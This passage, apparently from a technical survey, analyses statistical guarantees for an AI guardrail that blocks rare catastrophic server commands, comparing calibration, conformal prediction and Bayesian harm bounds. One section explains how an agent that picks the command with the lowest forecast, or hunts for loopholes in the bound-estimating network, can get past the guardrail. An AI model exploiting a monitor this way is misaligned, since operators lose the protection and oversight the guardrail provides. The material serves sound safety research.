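Some harms leave a clear record but almost never happen. Suppose one server command in 10,000 would destroy the company by deleting its customer records and every backup. If the operator considers that loss as bad as blocking 10,000 harmless commands, the guardrail should block every command with a risk above 0.01%. Its forecasts then have to be accurate on a scale 100 times finer than for the earlier 1% threshold.

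### How many cases it takes

The table shows how many cases each guarantee needs before it reaches one in 10,000. The two rows for adversarial sequences ignore constants and logarithms.

| Guarantee | What has to reach 0.01% | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration, adversarial sequence | average error, T^(−1/3) | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Smooth calibration, adversarial sequence | average error, T^(−1/2) | 100,000,000 |
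| No losses in independent trials | 95% upper limit on the risk | 30,000 |
| Conformal prediction set | rate of missed answers | 9,999 |

At a million commands a day, a trillion commands take about 2,700 years and 100 million take 100 days. Recent progress on the rates barely shortens these times. Dai and Fishelson's exponent lowers the trillion commands to about 740 billion, and Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can improve on the √T rate for smooth calibration.

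Even these numbers are too low, because a guardrail that gives every command a 0% risk also has an average error of 0.01%. Bringing the error down to a tenth of the risk would take 10¹⁵ commands for the first row and 10¹⁰ for the second.

These are worst cases, in which an adversary can make losses as common as it likes. If the risk stays at 0.01%, a million commands cause about 100 losses, give or take 10, and a forecaster that always predicts 0.01% has an average error of only about 0.001%. But the operator can rely on that smaller error only by assuming that the risk stays low.

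If the risk were 0.01%, the chance of seeing no loss in 30,000 trials would be 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. An operator who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.01%. The test is hard to pass, because even a guardrail with half that risk would get through 30,000 trials without a loss only 22% of the time.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) point out in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that with fewer than 9,999 held-out cases, a conformal range at this level is infinitely wide. With exactly 9,999, the range is finite but depends entirely on the largest held-out error. There is a 37% chance that its real miss rate is above 0.01%, and a 5% chance that it is above 0.03%. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying below 0.01% needs about 30,000 held-out cases. The calculation is the same as for the trials, because the miss rate exceeds 0.01% only if no held-out error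 is among the largest 0.01% in the population.

### Disasters that fit inside an average

Suppose a guardrail assigns a one-in-a-million risk to each of a million commands, and 100 of them destroy the records. Each miss adds at most 1 to the total calibration error, so the misses add at most 100, well within the roughly 10,000 that the T^(2/3) bound allows. *TCE* (2023) points out that a calibration error may be small because the forecasts are good or only because the event is rare.

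Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025), in *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration*, use a measure that punishes confident misses more. For each forecast value, they take the relative entropy between the observed frequency and the forecast, and multiply it by the number of rounds with that forecast. The table compares three measures for the guardrail with 100 misses. The last column gives the total error that worst-case guarantees allow, ignoring constants and logarithms:

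| Measure of the gap | This guardrail's total error | Allowed after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 99 | 10,000 |
| Squared difference | 0.01 | 100 |
| Relative entropy | 360 | 100 |

Only relative entropy puts the guardrail over the limit, but the logarithms multiply the last allowance by about 80, so 360 is again acceptable. If the same pattern continues, the guardrail exceeds the limit after a few hundred million commands, compared with about a trillion under the absolute measure. This is an improvement, although Luo and colleagues' proof assumes that the whole sequence is fixed in advance.

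### Making severe errors count for more

Another remedy is to give small forecasts more weight. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) argues that distinguishing a risk of 1% from one of 0.1% may matter much more than distinguishing 30% from 30.1%, and suggests emphasizing forecasts near 0 and 1. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) describes proportional calibration, which divides each error by the forecast, so the same error counts 100 times as much at a forecast of 0.1% as at 10%.

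Weights make an error more visible but don't add any data. To estimate a risk of 0.01% to within about a tenth of its value, an operator must observe around 100 losses, which takes about a million commands.

Weighting by the size of the loss also raises the error a guarantee allows. Decision guarantees usually assume that payoffs lie between −1 and 1, as Qiao and Zhao do. If we assign a loss of 1 to blocking a command and 10,000 to losing everything, a regret bound of √T becomes 10,000 × √T. After a million commands, the bound is 10 million, ten times the loss from blocking every command. It becomes informative only after more than 100 million commands.

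Guarantees are more useful when dangerous commands have their own groups. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for adversarial sequences whose average forecast is nearly right within every group on a list. In a group with n rounds, the average is off by at most about 1/√n, ignoring logarithms. Even a small group therefore has its own error limit, whereas a limit on total error would allow all of the error to fall in that group.

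Suppose every disastrous command belongs to a group that makes up 1% of all commands, and 1% of the commands in that group are disastrous. The average forecast for the group is between 0.9% and 1.1% after a million commands from the group, or 100 million in all. Without the group, forecasting the overall risk of 0.01% with the same relative accuracy would take 10 billion commands. The reduction depends on someone listing the right group.

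An operator may also care much more about forecasts that are too low than about ones that are too high. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a loss function with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. In one special case, an estimate p of a true probability q has a loss of

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

An estimate ten times too low incurs a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high incurs a loss of 1.4. Forecasters still minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe, so the heavier penalty for underestimates gives them no incentive to exaggerate. In this special case the loss is infinite when p is zero, so the general version adds a small correction that keeps it finite.

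A strictly one-sided guarantee is easy to satisfy, since a guardrail that assigns every command a 100% risk never underestimates. It must therefore come with a measure of excess caution. For conformal sets, Zhou and colleagues report the average shortfall below the target coverage separately from the average excess. An operator can then set a strict limit on the shortfall, which is the safety risk, and compare the methods that meet it by their excess.

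### Estimating risks beyond the data

Flood engineers often have to estimate the size of a flood larger than any on record. Extreme value theory does this by fitting a curve to the largest observations and extending it. Pasche and colleagues apply the same idea to conformal scores. Above a high level u, they approximate the distribution of a score S by

P(S > y) ≈ P(S > u) × (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

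where σ sets the scale and ξ determines how slowly the tail thins out.

For example, suppose an operator tests a predictor on 1,000 held-out commands, and its estimate of deleted data is off by more than 3 GB in 50 of them. If σ is 1 GB, the error exceeded once in 10,000 commands is 11.6 GB when ξ is 0.1 and 21.2 GB when ξ is 0.3. Fifty errors are too few to distinguish reliably between these values of ξ. Pasche and colleagues therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval for this error level instead of the best estimate. In their application to river floods, this improved on ordinary conformal prediction, whose ranges were either infinite or too narrow.

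The guarantee is weaker than the usual conformal one. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the coverage as asymptotic and dependent on assumptions. The method also requires that the harm vary in severity and that large cases follow the pattern of smaller ones. If a software fault wipes every backup at once, the sizes of ordinary deletions may be no help in predicting it.

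Researchers can estimate small probabilities more directly when the rare event is a language model's own output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

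To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correct for the difference. If a harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the less safe version, it counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 0.01%. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling directly from the original model.

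Even smaller probabilities are harder to estimate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) posed the problem for small models with random inputs. Parulekar and Liu studied outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Estimators that search for triggering inputs often find none and return zero, the worst answer for a safety check. Parulekar and Liu's method multiplies the probabilities of passing each of several stages, so five stages with a 10% chance each give 10⁻⁵. It usually did best when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

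These methods could help estimate how often an AI agent will propose a destructive command. They don't help the guardrail predict what a given command will do to the server. Angell and colleagues' correction requires the probability of each answer under both versions of the model, and nobody can calculate such probabilities for a hidden fault in a storage system.

### Choosing actions because they look safe

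All these estimates can fail if an agent uses the forecasts to choose its actions. Suppose 99% of the possible commands carry a 0.005% risk, and the guardrail forecasts this correctly. The other 1% carry a 1% risk, but the guardrail rates them at 0.001%. For each task, the agent can pick a command at random, or look at 100 random commands and run the one with the lowest forecast:

| How the agent picks a command | Average forecast | Actual loss rate |
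|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.005% | 0.015% |
| Lowest forecast out of 100 | 0.0025% | 0.64% |

When the agent picks the command with the lowest forecast, the chosen commands look twice as safe, but the losses are about 40 times as large. This can happen even if the agent has no bad intentions, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 commands is misjudged, and a misjudged command always has the lowest forecast.

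Calibration at each forecast value protects against this. If commands rated at 0.001% caused losses 0.001% of the time, an agent that chose by forecast alone would do no harm. An agent might also use other information to pick the worst commands among those with the same forecast. Online calibration covers this case too, because it applies to the commands the agent submits, however the agent chose them. Online calibration requires the operator to learn the outcomes and to hide each forecast until the agent has committed to a command. If the agent has already compared 100 forecasts, the guardrail can draw a new forecast for the chosen command.

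For any threshold, Qiao and Zhao's step calibration error directly compares the total losses with the total forecasts over all commands rated at or below that threshold, which are the commands a guardrail allows. A forecaster can keep the gap to the order of √(T log T) on any sequence of T commands. Ignoring constants, that is about 3,700 losses after a million commands, and the average gap per command falls to 0.01% only after about two billion. So although the guarantee applies to the commands a guardrail allows, it is still too weak for very rare harms.

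Marginal coverage doesn't protect against selection. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that coverage can be far below its target on the cases someone picks out as interesting. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an example from drug discovery, where more than 30% of the prediction sets that marked a compound as active were wrong, although the target error rate was 1%. This can happen because an error rate of 1% allows 100 errors among 10,000 compounds, and if all of them fall among the 300 most promising, a third of the prediction sets for those 300 are wrong.

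Jin and Ren compare a chosen case only with the held-out cases that the same rule would have chosen in its place. This restores the target coverage for chosen cases if the data were exchangeable before the selection and the rule does not depend on the order of the held-out cases. However, it leaves fewer cases for comparison. If the rule picks one command in 100, a prediction set at the 0.01% level needs about a million held-out commands to be informative.

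### Harms that have never happened

A Bayesian predictor can assign a probability to a harm that has never occurred. Suppose a theory with a posterior weight of 0.1% implies that a new command will wipe every backup, while all the other theories imply that it is harmless. The posterior average probability of harm is then 0.1%, which could not have come from counting past losses, and the guardrail blocks the command.

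But if the data so far are not evidence for or against the theory, its weight comes from the prior. A guardrail that initially gave the theory a weight of 0.001% would let the command run. The prior matters even after many harmless trials. The coin-toss forecaster, which initially treats every level of risk as equally likely, needs 9,998 harmless trials before its forecast falls to 0.01%. A forecaster whose prior already favours tiny risks may need none.

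Bengio and colleagues' harm bound depends less on the exact weights, because any theory on the shortlist can block a command. If realizability holds, the bound also covers actions an agent selects by searching, because it applies to every possible action at once.

For rare disasters, the chance that the bound fails also matters. A 1% chance of failure is 100 times the risk that the operator wants to exclude. In the earlier example with a prior of 10⁻⁶, lowering that chance to 0.01% reduces the shortlist's cutoff α from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁰ and makes the guardrail even more cautious. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit the resulting overcaution.

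They also leave open how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the neural network that estimates the bound. An agent that searches for the lowest estimate will tend to find commands for which the network most underestimates the exact bound, and the theorem covers only the exact bound.

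## Which jobs of the Bayesian posterior can these guarantees take over, and can the two be combined?

The designers of the Scientist AI want more from the posterior than a risk estimate for each command. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues described in 2026 has to answer any question that someone can put as a true-or-false statement, including questions about an agent's motives and about what would happen if the system released a particular answer. The 2024 harm bounds also use the posterior's list of theories. The table shows which other guarantee comes closest to doing each job:

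| Job | Closest guarantee | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for observable events | Multicalibration or outcome indistinguishability | Recorded outcomes, with enough cases in every group that matters |
| Probabilities for hidden facts | Multicalibration, if some of the facts come to light | Checked cases that resemble the unchecked ones |
| Answers to "what if" questions | Performative omniprediction | Decisions assigned at random |
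| Answers that are coherent with one another | Calibration of joint forecasts | A small number of questions |
| A set of plausible theories | None | |

### Job by job

Multicalibration can replace the posterior where the logs record outcomes and harms are common enough to count. The sorting guardrail's 4.1% for backup commands came from counting losses, without any theory of why those commands fail. A posterior with good theories might reach the same number from fewer cases, but only the counting method has a proof that holds even when every theory is false. For very rare harms, counting requires too many cases.

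These guarantees are harder to apply to hidden facts. The Scientist AI treats the truth of each claim in its training data as a hidden variable, which it infers from other data that the variable helps explain, such as measurements and other sources' statements. Some of these facts later come to light. For example, an engineer can test a vendor's claim that its software never overwrites old backups. Developers could therefore multicalibrate the predictor on checked claims. The guarantee extends to unchecked claims only if, within each group, they are true as often as the checked ones, but engineers tend to check the claims they doubt. If 60% of the checked claims and 95% of the others are true, a forecast of 60% is calibrated for the checked claims but much too low for the others. An agent's intentions may never come to light, and then only a theory that connects intentions with behaviour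 can give them a probability.

A "what if" question asks what an action would cause, which can differ from what usually accompanies it. Suppose an operator makes an extra copy of the records before every backup command and before no other command. The copies cut the loss rate of backup commands from 4.1% to 1%, while other commands cause losses 0.1% of the time. A forecaster calibrated on these logs predicts a 1% chance of loss for commands with a copy and 0.1% for commands without one. Treating that difference as the effect of copying would wrongly imply that a copy makes loss ten times as likely. Calibrating separately on backup commands doesn't help, because the logs contain no backup command without a copy. Kim and Perdomo's performative omnipredictor avoids the problem by assigning decisions at random.

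The posterior can sometimes be used to answer such a question without an experiment, because its causal models can apply what was learned in other settings. Bengio and colleagues require every mechanism behind a future event to be identical to one behind some past event, so a model that has learned elsewhere how copies protect files can predict what happens when there is no copy. This assumes that the world's mechanisms are stable, and the accuracy of the answer depends on the causal model. They also suggest running small experiments in which a released prediction affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the training data. A calibration method could learn from the same experiments.

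Calibration also doesn't make answers coherent. Suppose that 0.5% of commands destroy records and another 0.5% only crash the server. A predictor gives backup commands a 4.1% chance of destroying records and all other commands a 0.1% chance. For the event that a command destroys records *or* crashes the server, it gives every command a 1% chance, the overall frequency. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Yet the predictor gives a backup command a higher chance of destroying records than of destroying records or crashing the server, and no probability distribution allows that.

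One repair is to move the two forecasts to the nearest pair that obeys the rules of probability, here 2.55% for both. This lowers their total squared error whatever happens, but it replaces a correct 4.1% with a number that is too low. Forecasting every combination of answers and calibrating those joint forecasts would avoid the contradiction. But 20 yes-or-no questions can have over a million combinations, and the worst-case guarantees are already poor for ten outcomes.

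The exact posterior is coherent by definition. The Scientist AI's network only approximates it, and Bengio and colleagues expect that in practice the network will never represent a fully consistent distribution. An auditor can at least check coherence without waiting for outcomes, by asking the network related questions, even about hidden facts, and looking for contradictions in its answers.

None of the guarantees supplies a set of theories. A conformal set lists possible answers to one question, such as "safe" and "lost", but gives no theory that someone could use to answer questions about the next command. Bariletto, Ho and Rinaldo (2025) build conformal sets of hypotheses in *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models*. They draw hypotheses from the posterior, score each by how close it is to other draws, and keep a region that contains a new draw with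 a chosen probability, such as 95%. They stress that "coverage" here means posterior probability and implies nothing about the process that generated the data. The region contains only false hypotheses if all the hypotheses under consideration are false.

Such a region would also work poorly for the harm bounds, because it leaves out the most unusual hypotheses, and a cautious guardrail needs to keep unlikely theories that predict disaster. It would take about 100 million draws to limit the omitted share to a hundred-millionth of the posterior, the cutoff in the earlier server example.

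### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues define "epistemic caution" as rarely being confident when the posterior is not. For a tolerance ρ, the predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability below ρ/2 while the posterior gives more than ρ, or if it gives more than 1 − ρ/2 while the posterior gives less than 1 − ρ. With ρ at 1%, the dangerous failure for the server guardrail is a forecast below 0.5% for a command when the posterior gives more than 1%. The predictor is epistemically cautious if the share of questions it fails on, out of those it will face in use, tends to zero as training continues.

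The proof is short because it assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all of those questions. In every failure the two probabilities differ by more than ρ/2, so failures become rare once nearly all errors are smaller than ρ/2. Epistemic caution therefore follows from convergence and gives no separate reason to expect convergence. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some rare questions, much as an established scientific theory can fail when experiments reach new conditions.

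Calibration can't test epistemic caution directly, because it compares forecasts with outcomes, not with the posterior, which may be wrong. Suppose the predictor and the posterior both give a 0.1% chance of destroying records to commands that do so 2% of the time. The predictor is then epistemically cautious but badly calibrated. If the posterior instead gives 5% to commands that the predictor correctly rates at 0.1%, the predictor is calibrated but isn't epistemically cautious on any of them.

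Even when the posterior is right, ordinary calibration can miss a failure, just as it missed the constant guardrail's error on backup commands. Multicalibration would reveal the failure if one of its groups consisted of the commands on which the predictor is overconfident.

Developers could run a better test from outside by using invented worlds. They could describe a random procedure for building a small system, run the procedure, show the predictor some of the system's behaviour and ask about the rest. The description fixes the prior, so the exact posterior is well defined and sometimes easy to compute. The developers also know every hidden fact, including any goal that the procedure gave to a simulated agent. Over many such worlds, the exact posterior is calibrated by construction, but so is a predictor that ignores the evidence and repeats the prior. The developers should therefore also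 compare log losses, which the exact posterior minimizes on average. This would test the predictor's inference, though only in worlds simple enough to invent, and it would not show whether the prior suits the real world.

### Conformal sets around a Bayesian predictor

The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to keep the Bayesian predictor and use its probabilities as the conformal score. *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) describes the full conformal version. For each possible answer, the method adds the new case with that answer to the data, updates the posterior, and compares the answer's probability with those of the known answers in the other cases. It keeps the answer unless its probability ranks among the lowest. As with other conformal methods, the resulting set has the target coverage on exchangeable data even if the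 model is wrong.

The Bayesian model makes the sets small. Deliu and Liseo give the example of official statistics for small areas, where a model improves estimates for an area with little data by using data from other areas.

Updating the posterior from scratch for every possible answer takes a lot of computation. In 2021, Edwin Fong and Chris Holmes avoided most of this work by reweighting theories they had already sampled. Suppose a command has a 10% chance of destroying records under one theory and a 30% chance under another, and the two theories have equal weight. To consider the answer "lost", the method multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of a loss, then rescales. The weights become 25% and 75%, and the forecast of a loss rises from 20% to 25%, without any new fitting.

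Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, use a split version that requires less computation. They look for the smallest sets whose coverage reaches the target for at least a chosen share of possible held-out samples, 80% in their experiments. In one experiment, they predicted the progression of diabetes in 442 patients, with a coverage target of 80%. Under a reasonable prior, ordinary Bayesian intervals covered 78.5% of the outcomes. Under a prior that strongly favoured small errors, they covered only 49.2%, while the conformal version covered 80.0% with intervals nearly twice as long. Fong and Holmes's method covered 79.2% but took about six times as long to calibrate. An average of 80.0% suggests that Wu and colleagues' method often fell below 80% on individual splits of the data, and so probably missed its stricter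 goal here.

The largest gain came from an artificial problem in which the outcome falls near one of two values that are 4 units apart. A method that outputs a single interval has to include the empty space between them:

| Method | Average size of set | Coverage (target 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 4.82 | 76.0% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 4.67 | 80.0% |
| Snell and Griffiths's threshold rule | 2.06 | 82.1% |
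| Bayesian conformal prediction | 2.07 | 82.6% |

The drop from 4.82 to 2.07 is larger than the improvement from the new way of choosing a threshold. The older rule by Jake Snell and Thomas Griffiths did just as well when it used the same kind of score, because both methods can then output two separate intervals. Even someone who knew the true distribution would need a total length of about 2.05 for 80% coverage. The Bayesian model helped because it had learned that the distribution had two peaks.

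Matching the coverage target closely can also be the wrong aim. On a breast cancer dataset with two possible labels, ordinary Bayesian sets covered 98.9% of cases and had an average size of 1.05. Wu and colleagues' method reduced coverage to 82.5%, closer to the 80% target, and average size to 0.83. At least 17% of the patients therefore received an empty set. A safety check should not discard correct answers to meet a target exactly. An operator would need to set the target much higher or treat an empty set as a reason to ask a person.

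For the server, the guardrail could score each command by its posterior probability of harm and use conformal risk control to choose the blocking threshold. It could still use the posterior for questions about motives and untried actions. The added guarantee would cover only the average loss from the guardrail's decisions, and only while new commands resemble the held-out ones.

### Are conformal outputs probabilities?

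*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to treat a conformalized posterior as a repaired posterior and go on reasoning with it. Turning conformal sets into probabilities requires an extra step, and the natural choice for that step leads to a contradiction.

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the amounts that two commands delete, and suppose they are exchangeable and never exactly equal. Before anyone sees either amount, Y₂ is as likely to be the larger one as the smaller one. The conformal guarantee needs only this. Someone who reads it as a posterior probability makes a stronger claim, that whatever Y₁ turns out to be, Y₂ has a 50% chance of being larger. For any amount M, this would imply

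P(both above M) = 2 × P(Y₁ > M and Y₂ > Y₁) = P(Y₁ > M)

The first step holds because each amount is equally likely to be the larger, and the second uses the supposed 50% chance. Then whenever one deletion exceeded M, the other would certainly exceed it too. Since this would hold for every M, the two amounts would always be equal, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Datta and colleagues prove the general version, in which the next value is equally likely to fall into each gap between all the earlier values. No ordinary exchangeable probability distribution has these conditional probabilities at every sample size. A looser theory of probability allows them, but David Lane and William Sudderth showed in 1975 that anyone with such beliefs will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. None of this affects coverage, which is an average over the data that might have appeared.

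Treating conformal sets as beliefs also causes trouble when the predictor is used in a new setting. Suppose its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 GB for backup commands and 1 GB for the rest. On a server farm where 10% of commands are backup commands, split conformal prediction at 95% gives every command a margin of about 6.7 GB. On a farm where half are, the margin is 16.4 GB, so the same command gets a different range. A correct Bayesian model would give ordinary commands a margin of 2 GB and backup commands 19.6 GB on both farms, as would separate conformal thresholds for the two groups.

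This comparison favours the posterior because it assumes a correct model. A posterior built on false theories can also depend on the mix of commands, since the theory closest to the truth on one mix may not be the closest on another. The objection to treating conformal outputs as beliefs still holds. An operator can't calculate a command's expected loss from a set with 95% coverage, and there is no general rule for updating the set given new information about that command. Ranks also discard information that matters for decisions, because the largest error has the same rank whether it is 4 GB or 4,000 GB. Datta and colleagues recommend keeping an ordinary predictive distribution for updating and decisions, and applying conformal prediction as a final check. The combined server guardrail fits this advice.

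### Hypotheses that leave things open

Another response to the failure of realizability is to require less of each hypothesis. Arthur Dempster took a step in this direction in the 1960s with lower and upper probabilities, which Datta and colleagues identify as an ancestor of conformal prediction. Suppose that 49 of 999 recorded commands deleted more than 40 GB. The recorded amounts leave 1,000 gaps where the next amount could fall, and Dempster's method gives each gap a probability of 0.1%. Of these gaps, 49 lie entirely above 40 GB and one contains it, so the probability of a deletion above 40 GB is between 4.9% and 5.0%. If no command has ever deleted 5,000 GB, the probability that the next one will is between 0 and 0.1%. These bounds reflect ignorance about the unseen range, but they still rely on exchangeability and give no information about how one command differs from another.

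More generally, a forecaster can work with a whole set of probability distributions and report the lowest and highest probabilities they give an event. This helps only if the set contains the truth. For example, the coin-toss forecaster could replace its one prior with every prior that counts as two imaginary tosses, however they are split between heads and tails. After n tosses with r heads, its forecasts for heads range from r/(n + 2) to (r + 2)/(n + 2). After 1,000 values from the sticky chain, half of them 1s, the range is 49.9% to 50.1%, but the true chance of another 1 after a 1 is 90%. The narrow range misses the true chance because every distribution in the set treats the tosses as independent.

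Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is a theory for learners that can't hold a full model of their world. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions that may fix some features of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might be that every second digit of a sequence is 0, with no restriction on the others. The learner has a prior over such hypotheses and judges a plan by its expected result in the worst case the hypotheses allow. If one of the hypotheses is true and the collection is learnable, the learner eventually does about as well as that hypothesis guarantees, even if the unrestricted digits are too complicated to model.

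This is a much weaker assumption than realizability, but the learner still needs a true partial hypothesis with positive prior weight. Learnability usually also requires that early mistakes do no permanent damage, but losing every backup is permanent. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents that choose plans. A predictor without goals could use infra-Bayesian sets of distributions, but the worst-case rule would have to be part of the guardrail around the predictor.

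Bengio and colleagues listed partial theories as an open problem in 2024. Partial theories would also be easier to compute with, since a complete theory of the evidence will generally be too large. The existing proof of the harm bounds can't use them, because Bayes' rule needs the probability that each theory assigns to all the data.

Betting could replace Bayes' rule here. An imaginary gambler bets against a partial theory, such as "restore commands on a nearly full disk cause losses at most 0.5% of the time", on terms that give no expected profit if the theory is true. By Ville's inequality, the gambler then has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 100. A guardrail that drops a theory only after such a win therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping a given true theory. For each command, the guardrail can use the highest risk allowed by any surviving theory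 that covers that command. This is an upper bound on the true risk as long as a true theory that covers the command survives. No theory needs a prior weight or has to describe the whole server. If the guarantee relies on ten true theories for different commands, the chance of dropping any of them is at most 10%.

A vague theory on the list can make this construction too cautious. For example, the theory that restore commands cause losses at most 50% of the time is probably true, so it would never be ruled out and would block every restore command. Whoever writes the list has to leave such theories out, but the more precise the remaining theories are, the less likely it is that one of them is true.

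### Which target to aim for

The best argument for keeping the posterior as the target is that it gives every question one right answer. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only if the predictor matches the posterior on every question. A wrong answer about a hidden motive or an untried command therefore counts as an error, even if no outcome ever reveals it. Guarantees on outcomes do not constrain those answers, so a predictor that underestimates the danger of untried commands can pass every test. The posterior also has no strategy, so although a false theory can make it wrong, its errors are not chosen to bring anything about.

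Having a single target also supports the argument that dangerous predictors are rare. Suppose that seriously harming the users of a mental-health chatbot requires 100 conversational turns with each of 100 people, and that a guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of the predictors at a given level of training loss make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration. Real errors would not be independent, since one mistaken idea of what harms people could produce all 10,000. But such a mistake would also produce many disagreements with the posterior, which training is supposed to reduce.

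The argument for guarantees on outcomes is that an operator needs to know how many records the approved commands will destroy, and matching the posterior gives that number only if the posterior is right. Calibration, outcome indistinguishability and conformal coverage don't require realizability, which nobody can verify. They apply to any predictor, including one whose developer reveals nothing about its training, and an outsider can check them with a record of forecasts and outcomes.

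The guarantees are also useful against ordinary failures. In the diabetes experiment, a bad prior in an ordinary regression reduced coverage to 49%, and about 77 held-out patients were enough to restore it. A coherent Bayesian can't make a correction that its prior did not allow for, as Dawid found, but an operator can. If all of a guardrail's theories are wrong about backup commands, the losses among the commands it allows will show this.
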